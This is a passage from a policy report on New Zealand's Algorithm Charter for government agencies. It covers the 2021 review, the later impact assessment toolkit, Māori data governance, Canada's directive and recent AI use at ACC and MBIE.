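The Charter does not define "algorithm", which caused confusion. Some agencies had hundreds of processes and found it laborious to decide which ones the Charter covered. They were unsure about algorithms that inform policy or funding, and about tools that save time without directly informing decisions. They were also unsure whether to count each business rule or a whole set of rules. This matters in the benefit system, where a single income limit is trivial but a set of rules can leave a case manager with no discretion.

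The reviewers still advised against a definition, because one might exclude algorithms by accident. They wanted Stats NZ to publish more examples instead.

*Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), an international comparison by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, offered another solution. It drew on more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, and on interviews in several countries, including New Zealand. It found that vague terms had hampered such policies, but favoured broad definitions covering any system that automates, aids or replaces human decisions. Under such a definition, an agency could leave out a tool that informs no decision. Many business rules would be covered, however, and agencies had objected in 2020 to the workload from a wide scope.

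### Rating the risk

Most agencies found the risk matrix too simple to be of much use, especially those that used algorithms heavily. Some relied on their own risk tools instead. Others worried that the matrix was too easy to "game" because each agency rated itself. When agencies shared case studies, some thought that the agency responsible for a key algorithm had underestimated its risk. Officials had expected civil society groups to object to self-assessment, but agencies objected too.

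The matrix could also miss some kinds of harm. Agencies pointed out that it considers direct effects on people, and so may underrate an algorithm that shapes wider social policy. Andrew Chen, a researcher at the Koi Tū centre and one of the ten experts in the review, noted in *The Algorithm Charter* that the Charter's concern with unintended harms to New Zealanders leaves out people overseas and the environment. On a literal reading, that would exclude most of the people Immigration New Zealand's visa triage tool sorts.

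The reviewers suggested a more detailed assessment with questions about an algorithm's purpose, benefits, risks and effects. An agency that rated an algorithm as low risk would have to say why. Canada already had an algorithm impact assessment of this kind. However, the reviewers warned that completing one for every process might be too much work.

A longer form would not by itself stop agencies from underrating the risk of their own tools. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners, public agencies had used most existing impact assessments mainly to check themselves, and often had not published them. To prevent gaming more directly, some reviewees suggested involving someone independent in the rating.

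### Measuring bias

Some agencies lacked the expertise to measure bias or to weigh one type of bias against another. An invented example shows why they have to choose between types. Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and the tool flags 500 people, of whom 300 reoffend. In group B, 200 people will reoffend, and the tool flags 200 people, of whom 120 reoffend.

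The tool performs equally well for both groups on two measures. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who reoffend. But it wrongly flags 40% of the people in group A who will not reoffend (200 of 500), compared with 10% in group B (80 of 800). Making those rates equal would make flags less reliable for one group, or make the tool catch a smaller share of that group's reoffenders. An agency has to decide which inequality is worse, and the Charter contains no guidance on how to decide.

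The reviewers called for detailed guidance with technical descriptions of how to assess bias, and a list of free software for the purpose. They also noted that human decisions, which algorithms often replace, are biased too. Agencies therefore have reason to compare a tool with the process it replaces, which requires measuring both.

### Partnership with Māori

Most agencies already had ways of consulting Māori, such as internal reference groups. Some had appointed, or were appointing, specialists in Māori data, and some had consulted individual iwi about algorithms. But most did not know what the partnership commitment required in practice, as Te Mana Raraunga had predicted in its submission on the draft.

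Agencies kept turning to the same small group of experts in Māori data and te ao Māori, often without paying them. Each agency approached them separately, so the experts probably had to explain the same things repeatedly. One expert said that officials understood so little about Māori data sovereignty that it was hard to help them.

The Charter had set Māori data sovereignty aside for separate consideration. The reviewers concluded that this did not work, because agencies could not embed a te ao Māori perspective without knowing how to apply Māori data sovereignty to their own data. Some agencies were waiting for a model of Māori data governance that Stats NZ was helping to design.

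In the meantime, the reviewers wanted Stats NZ to work with Māori data experts on guidance with concrete examples, and to remind agencies to involve Māori from the start of a project. They suggested drawing on the recommendations in Te Mana Raraunga's submission. Shared guidance would make better use of the experts' time, but it would not give Māori the authority over data that Te Mana Raraunga had sought. The reviewers' remit did not allow them to propose that change to the Charter.

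### Human oversight and redress

Few agencies extensively used automated decisions without human input. Where they did, the decisions mainly gave people something or applied to people who had opted in. Some agencies had people check an algorithm's output twice.

Experts warned the reviewers, as Otago researchers had in 2018, that people can come to rely too much on such systems. Gavaghan's panel had told the police the same. Both the experts and the panel were arguing that an agency needs to know whether its staff really question the results, not that it should reduce human involvement.

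People affected by a decision also had little recourse. Someone with a privacy complaint could go to the Privacy Commissioner, but no equivalent body handled complaints about algorithms. Experts contrasted this with Britain, where people had used judicial review to challenge decisions involving facial recognition. New Zealand courts can also review government decisions, so the contrast is overdrawn, but going to court is demanding. The reviewers suggested that a new oversight body could take complaints about breaches of the Charter's principles, although RNZ's *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* (2022) reported that they had offered no solution.

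### How much enforcement

No agency told the reviewers that the Charter had stifled innovation, and most saw no significant compliance burden. Agencies valued having a single charter across government, which helped them manage public perceptions and gave data teams a basis for discussing resources with senior managers. In *Lessons learned one year on*, Stoner (2022), who conducted the review with a colleague, reported "almost universal support" for the Charter.

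But agencies had barely begun the most demanding work. Listing algorithms takes much less effort than testing each one for bias or consulting the people it affects, and the reviewers expected most of the effort to come later. The main evidence that the charter required a lot of resources is the unnamed organisation that had declined to sign for that reason. The reviewers doubted its estimate of the work but acknowledged that it was better placed than most to make one. The organisation was considering signing in the near future.

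The reviewers thought that some greater enforcement might be needed to keep public trust, and that this need not hinder innovation. Most agencies agreed that the Charter could move slowly towards this. Whether the Charter should be voluntary was outside the review's scope, so the reviewers discussed measures that would leave it voluntary, such as a public register and non-binding audits. Archives New Zealand already audited agencies' record-keeping on a five-year cycle, which offered a model.

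The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners reported that putting the Charter into law was a prominent demand of New Zealand civil society. They found that binding legal frameworks can support consistent enforcement, but acknowledged that there was limited evidence on how well any of the policies they studied worked. They also praised the Charter's design for covering effects on groups as well as individuals and for making public participation a founding principle, though the Year 1 Review found little participation. Chen thought the Charter had done good overall, but criticised its lack of enforcement and central reporting, and the wide variation in how agencies applied it.

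### The proposals and the first response

The reviewers scored their proposals out of five for importance and for ease, where 5 is the most important or the easiest. They described the scores as subjective. These were the main proposals:

| Proposal | Importance | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| Community of practice for agencies to share examples and problems | 5 | 4 |
| Detailed guidance on measuring bias | 5 | 2 |
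| More detailed risk assessment tool | 3 | 3 |
| Public register of algorithms, updated annually | 4 | 2 |
| Oversight body | 4 | 1 |
| Non-binding audits of compliance | 3 | 1 |

The community of practice scored well because most agencies had been working on the Charter on their own, unsure whether others had found better methods. But it would mainly help officials. The register, the oversight body and the audits would do more to help outsiders check whether agencies were keeping their commitments, and the reviewers thought all three would be hard to achieve. Their score of 3 for the importance of audits seems low, given agencies' doubts about self-assessment.

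Taylor Fry dated the review 20 December 2021, but Stats NZ published it more than seven months later. In June 2022 the agency refused a request for a copy because publication was near, as Satterthwaite (2022) explained in *Official Information Act request*. The July briefing told the minister that Stats NZ supported the findings and was working out a phased approach to the recommendations. Stats NZ replied to a second request on 1 September, saying that an action plan did not exist or could not be found.

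Stats NZ had not finished assessing its own algorithms against the Charter either. It had tested draft questions on two internal case studies and planned a workshop for August 2021 to find ways to close the gaps. It cancelled the workshop because of a COVID-19 lockdown, moved staff to more urgent work, and had only recently resumed the assessment by September 2022.

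## What agencies have done since 2022

Stats NZ eventually drew up a plan to act on the Year 1 Review through the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments publish action plans and have them independently assessed. New Zealand's action plan for 2023 and 2024 included a commitment to help signatories carry out the Charter. Open Government Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use* lists three milestones: a community of practice by June 2023, a plan for the review's high-priority recommendations by December 2023, and tools and guidance for signatories by December 2024. All three were tasks for Stats NZ, and none required a signatory to publish anything or change an algorithm. The Partnership rated the commitment's ambition as low.

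Stats NZ launched the community of practice on time and released its main tool, an algorithm impact assessment toolkit, in December 2023, a year early. Stats NZ's *Is this algorithm harmful?* describes the three phases into which the agency sorted the review's 24 proposals. The first covered guidance and best practice, the second transparency and engagement, and the third oversight and governance. Stats NZ declared the first phase complete when it released the toolkit.

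Progress on the rest was slower. A new government took office in late 2023 and cut agencies' budgets. The Public Service Commission's *New Zealand’s Fourth Open Government Partnership Plan Self-Assessment Report 2025* (2025) rates two of the three milestones as completed and the third as partly completed. It attributes Stats NZ's limited work with stakeholders on the remaining recommendations to a shortage of resources.

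Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* (2025), an independent assessment, rates the Charter commitment as substantially complete, with moderate early results. That was a good result for this plan, in which only three of eight commitments were substantially or fully complete and none had significant results. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties called the plan the country's poorest performing since it joined the Partnership (Ecclestone, 2025, in *Comments Received*). The assessors based their rating of the Charter commitment mainly on Stats NZ's meetings and published documents, which are evidence of support for agencies but not of better decisions.

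### The community of practice

Officials first met on 1 June 2023, according to *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa*, a post on the government's data website, data.govt.nz. Agencies that had not signed the Charter could also join. Data.govt.nz's *How do we really bring the Charter to life?* describes the September meeting, where the Social Wellbeing Agency and Health New Zealand (a non-signatory) explained how they applied the Charter when assessing algorithms and AI.

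In March 2024 Elias Wyber, of the Ministry for the Environment, presented a scale on which agencies could rate their own progress. According to data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter CoP* (2024), members hoped the ratings would show which agencies could advise the others. Many agencies had rated themselves by June. data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter CoP*, the published account of the June meeting, mentions only "a range of maturity", although the ratings could have given the public its first comparison of signatories since the Year 1 Review.

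The police told the same meeting that a research contractor had used AI without informing them. The police had wondered who owned the data and whether using an offshore AI system might breach the Treaty. The contractor had used the AI safely, but the police decided to stop their suppliers from using AI at all. Other agencies left planning to check with their own suppliers. The 2021 reviewers had wanted this kind of exchange.

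The community was still meeting quarterly in December 2024, but it did not bring in many new signatories. data.govt.nz's *Government algorithm transparency and accountability* puts the total at 29 in July 2023, the same as in June 2026.

### The threshold test

Frith Tweedie, who had criticised the 2018 report for its lack of detail, designed the toolkit while at the consultancy Simply Privacy. It consists of a short threshold test, a full questionnaire, a report template and a user guide.

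An agency takes the threshold test while planning an algorithm. Stats NZ's *Algorithm Threshold Assessment Questionnaire* has four screening questions:

- Will the algorithm automate, aid, replace or inform operational decisions that are likely to have a material impact on people or groups?
- Will it do the same for policy decisions?
- Does the project involve AI that is likely to have a material impact?
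- Does the algorithm use sensitive personal information, such as ethnicity, nationality, health or finances?

If the answer to any of these is "yes" or "unsure", the agency should complete the full assessment. A material impact is one that could reasonably be expected to affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services in a real and potentially harmful way. Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* (2023) shows how much this depends on context, using the example of software that turns handwriting into text. The software is unlikely to have a material impact if an archive uses it to digitise old documents, but if an agency uses it to read application forms, it may misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances.

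Stats NZ intends to replace the Charter's risk matrix with the threshold test, which closes two of the matrix's loopholes. Under the test, a material impact can be intended or unintended, so a tool that helps officials refuse visas as planned would qualify. It is also enough for an algorithm to inform a decision, so an assessor cannot discount a tool's effects on the grounds that an officer makes the final decision.

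Immigration New Zealand would therefore find it hard to justify skipping a full assessment of its visa triage tool, which could fall in either the lowest or the highest corner of the matrix. Stats NZ lists decisions about access to immigration services as an example of material impact. If the tool uses nationality, as an immigration manager's account suggests, that alone would be enough to require a full assessment.

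If every answer is "no", a named official must sign a statement that the algorithm is low risk. The signature makes that official responsible for the rating, but the form does not require a reason for each answer.

### The full assessment

Stats NZ's *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire* has 12 sections and covers much that the Charter leaves vague. Agencies must describe how they will assess fairness and what trade-offs they have accepted. If the algorithm produces a confidence score, they must give the percentages of false positives and false negatives. They must also compare the algorithm's performance with that of the process it replaces. James Maclaurin had found almost none of this information in the 2018 report.

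Agencies must also answer questions about buying algorithms from suppliers, which the Charter does not cover. An agency must say what it knows about the supplier's training data and whether that data suits New Zealand. It must estimate how far staff might rely on the algorithm's recommendations instead of their own judgement, and explain how people can appeal. It must also imagine the worst realistic outcome, including the likely news headline.

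The section on Māori goes beyond the Charter's wording. It requires agencies to describe which Māori helped to design the algorithm, or why none did, and how they will maintain Māori data sovereignty. This requirement does not settle what Māori data sovereignty involves.

The agency then summarises its answers in a report for decision-makers. Stats NZ's template for this, *Algorithm impact assessment report* (2023), contains a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The agency rates each possible harm twice, before and after the planned safeguards. Critical risks are unacceptable, high and medium risks need safeguards and a decision to accept them, and low and very low risks are acceptable.

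The grid is more precise than the Charter's, but it can produce odd results. "Rare" means a likelihood below 20% in a 12-month period, and a rare harm is low risk even if its impact is severe. The examples of severe harm include death, so an agency that took the grid literally could rate its algorithm as low risk despite a 15% chance each year that it would contribute to someone's death. Stats NZ tells agencies to adapt the ratings to their own circumstances, and an agency that uses high-stakes algorithms would need to do so.

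The template's worked example is also too generous. It concerns a recruitment algorithm trained on an agency's past and present staff, which might exclude candidates of a different ethnicity, gender or physical ability. The initial risk rating is high because the harm is likely and its impact significant. After retraining, bias testing and better job descriptions, the example lowers the likelihood to unlikely and the impact to minimal, so the final rating is very low. Those safeguards should make unfair rejections less common, but a candidate who is still unfairly rejected misses out on the same job. If the impact had stayed significant, the final rating would have been medium.

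Agencies can adopt all or part of the toolkit. Their own staff can write and approve the assessments, and the toolkit does not require anyone independent to take part. Stats NZ expects most pilots to need no assessment, though it advises caution with high-risk ones. Immigration New Zealand's harm model was a pilot when the agency used it to deport people.

### Evidence that agencies use the Charter

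Stats NZ told the Open Government Partnership's assessors that, as of June 2025, it knew of no agency that had published a completed impact assessment. *Unified Guidance Is All You Need* (Bocacao, 2026), a master's thesis at Victoria University of Wellington on government AI guidance, also reports that none had been published. In December 2025, Bocacao searched each signatory's website for the word "algorithm" and found only one agency-wide list, the Ministry of Justice's.

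A search like this can show that information is hard for the public to find, but it can easily miss tools that an agency calls "models" or "automated decisions", or describes in a document the search does not cover. Agencies may also have done assessments without publishing them. Stats NZ's *Algorithm Impact Assessment toolkit*, the web page where agencies download the assessment forms, describes them as being for internal use.

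Some evidence suggests that agencies are using the Charter internally. According to Bocacao, the Defence Force is building both the Charter and the toolkit into its governance processes. The Ministry of Social Development has gone further by including its Charter commitments in a standard for automated decisions that has legal force under the Social Security Act. The standard is stricter than the Charter in places. It requires the ministry to remove any bias it identifies or reduce it to an acceptable level, whereas the Charter requires only that agencies manage bias. The standard also requires that a person carry out any requested review of an automated decision.

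The ministry's standard is the strongest example of the Charter's commitments becoming enforceable, but it applies to only one agency and depends on a law Parliament passed for that agency's work.

### Which of the 2021 proposals went ahead

In a separate tally, Bocacao sorts the review's proposals into seven groups. Two of these, the risk assessment tools and the community of practice, were complete. Guidance on partnership with Māori and technical guidance on bias and human oversight had advanced, mainly through the work of others. There was no public evidence of progress on the other three groups, which were new forms of public participation, an oversight body and a register of algorithms.

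The tally relies on public information and is out of date on one point. It lists the community of practice's last public update as September 2023, but the government's data website included accounts of three later meetings. Its count of completed work still matches the official record, in which Stats NZ has declared only the first phase finished.

The reviewers' scores for ease, out of five, were a good guide to what would happen:

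| 2021 proposal | Importance | Ease | Position by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community of practice | 5 | 4 | Began in June 2023 |
| More detailed risk assessment tool | 3 | 3 | Published in December 2023 |
| Detailed guidance on measuring bias | 5 | 2 | Relies partly on a Ministry of Social Development guide last updated in 2021 |
| Public register of algorithms | 4 | 2 | A register of AI promised by 2027 |
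| Oversight body | 4 | 1 | No public evidence of progress |
| Non-binding audits | 3 | 1 | No mechanism for auditing the safeguards agencies identify |

Importance was a much weaker guide to what went ahead. The risk assessment tool, which scored 3 for importance, went ahead, while the register and the oversight body, which both scored 4, did not. Starting with the easier tasks was reasonable, but it meant that officials got help before the public got any new way to check on them.

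### How Canada's rules compare

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the closest foreign equivalent to the Charter, and it is compulsory for the federal systems it covers. Agencies there answer a questionnaire that produces a score, which places each system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines the safeguards. Bocacao gives the example of peer review, which is not required at level I, requires at least one expert reviewer at levels II and III, and requires two at level IV. The Charter calls for regular peer review but leaves agencies to decide who does it.

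The directive also specifies what an explanation of a decision must contain and requires agencies to publish their impact assessments on a central website. Canada has reviewed the directive four times, twice since the release of ChatGPT. New Zealand has reviewed the Charter once and has not announced a review of the toolkit.

The Charter demands more than the Canadian directive in two respects. It commits agencies to engaging actively with people who have an interest in algorithms, whereas the directive requires engagement only when an impact assessment identifies a need. It also requires an Indigenous perspective in the development and use of algorithms, which the directive does not. Signatories have found these commitments the hardest to interpret, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether agencies meet them. This comparison covers only the rules and does not show that Canadian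 agencies follow theirs more closely.

### A second framework for AI

The Charter is no longer the only government-wide guidance on the use of algorithms. In 2025 the Government Chief Digital Officer issued the Public Service AI Framework, a strategy based on principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The framework did not replace the Charter, which remains the responsibility of the Government Chief Data Steward at Stats NZ.

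Bocacao found that every principle in the Framework except security has a counterpart in the Charter. A signatory that wants to use an AI system is therefore supposed to consult both documents and reconcile any differences itself. The Charter is meant to build public trust, while the Framework encourages agencies to adopt AI responsibly and emphasises innovation and efficiency. The Framework's version of the OECD principles also omits some of the original wording, including references to fairness and social justice.

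Neither document is binding. The Public Service Act allows officials who lead on a subject across government to set standards for public service agencies, but neither the Chief Data Steward nor the Chief Digital Officer has used that power for algorithms or AI. Bocacao wants them to use it, and to combine the technical guidance in a single manual like the one the government has for information security.

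The Chief Digital Officer has also promised a central register of AI by 2027. This would partly meet the 2021 proposal, but a register limited to AI could leave out many algorithms the Charter covers, such as the Ministry of Justice's debt-collection tools. Simple automation can do great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used averaged income figures to wrongly demand money from welfare recipients.

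### Te Kāhui Raraunga's proposal

Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, published a model for Māori data governance in 2023. This is probably the model that some agencies were waiting for at the time of the Year 1 Review. In 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga published a version for AI and called for an urgent overhaul of the Charter to bring it into line.

The 2023 model would give Māori more power than the Charter, which leaves agencies in control. As Bocacao summarises it, Māori should have the right to know whether anyone is using their data to develop or train algorithms. They should be free from data practices that discriminate or cause harm, intentionally or not. They should also be able to "interrogate and influence" practices that affect them, including operational algorithms. One of the model's values is to put iwi and Māori data in iwi and Māori hands, which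 is much closer to what Te Mana Raraunga sought in 2019 than the Charter is.

Stats NZ could adopt parts of the model without reopening the Charter. For example, the toolkit asks where an agency will store data, and Bocacao suggests also asking whether iwi have an interest in keeping it in New Zealand. But changing the forms would not transfer any authority. The 2021 reviewers had advised Stats NZ to work with Māori data experts on guidance, but the people it thanked for feedback on the toolkit included privacy and computing specialists and no specialist in Māori data.

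### Recent uses of AI at ACC and MBIE

Since June 2026, ACC has used an AI model to flag claimants whose compensation could be suspended. ACC has told critics that humans make the decisions. This would not exempt the model from a full impact assessment, because the threshold test includes algorithms that only inform a decision. An assessment would have to address whether staff were likely to defer to the model and how a claimant could challenge the result.

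Claimants may also be able to go to court. Bocacao reports a recent Court of Appeal ruling that government algorithms must be open to judicial review, whether or not they exercise a power set out in law. But judicial review tests whether a decision was lawful, so it may not help someone whose only complaint is that the model was wrong about them.

MBIE, which runs Immigration New Zealand, dropped a draft AI policy in March 2026, though it also had a policy on algorithms. It has tested AI on the less sensitive task of drafting ministerial letters. In a seven-person trial, most reviewers accepted the drafts or made only minor edits, which may mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were too trusting. An independent check for errors would help show which, though seven people are too few to settle the matter. Stats NZ's guidance does not require a full assessment for low-risk writing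 tasks such as drafting an email, but a letter that affected someone's access to a service could need one.

Neither case shows whether the agency applied the Charter. ACC and MBIE can assess their tools internally, and not publishing an assessment would not in itself breach the Charter.
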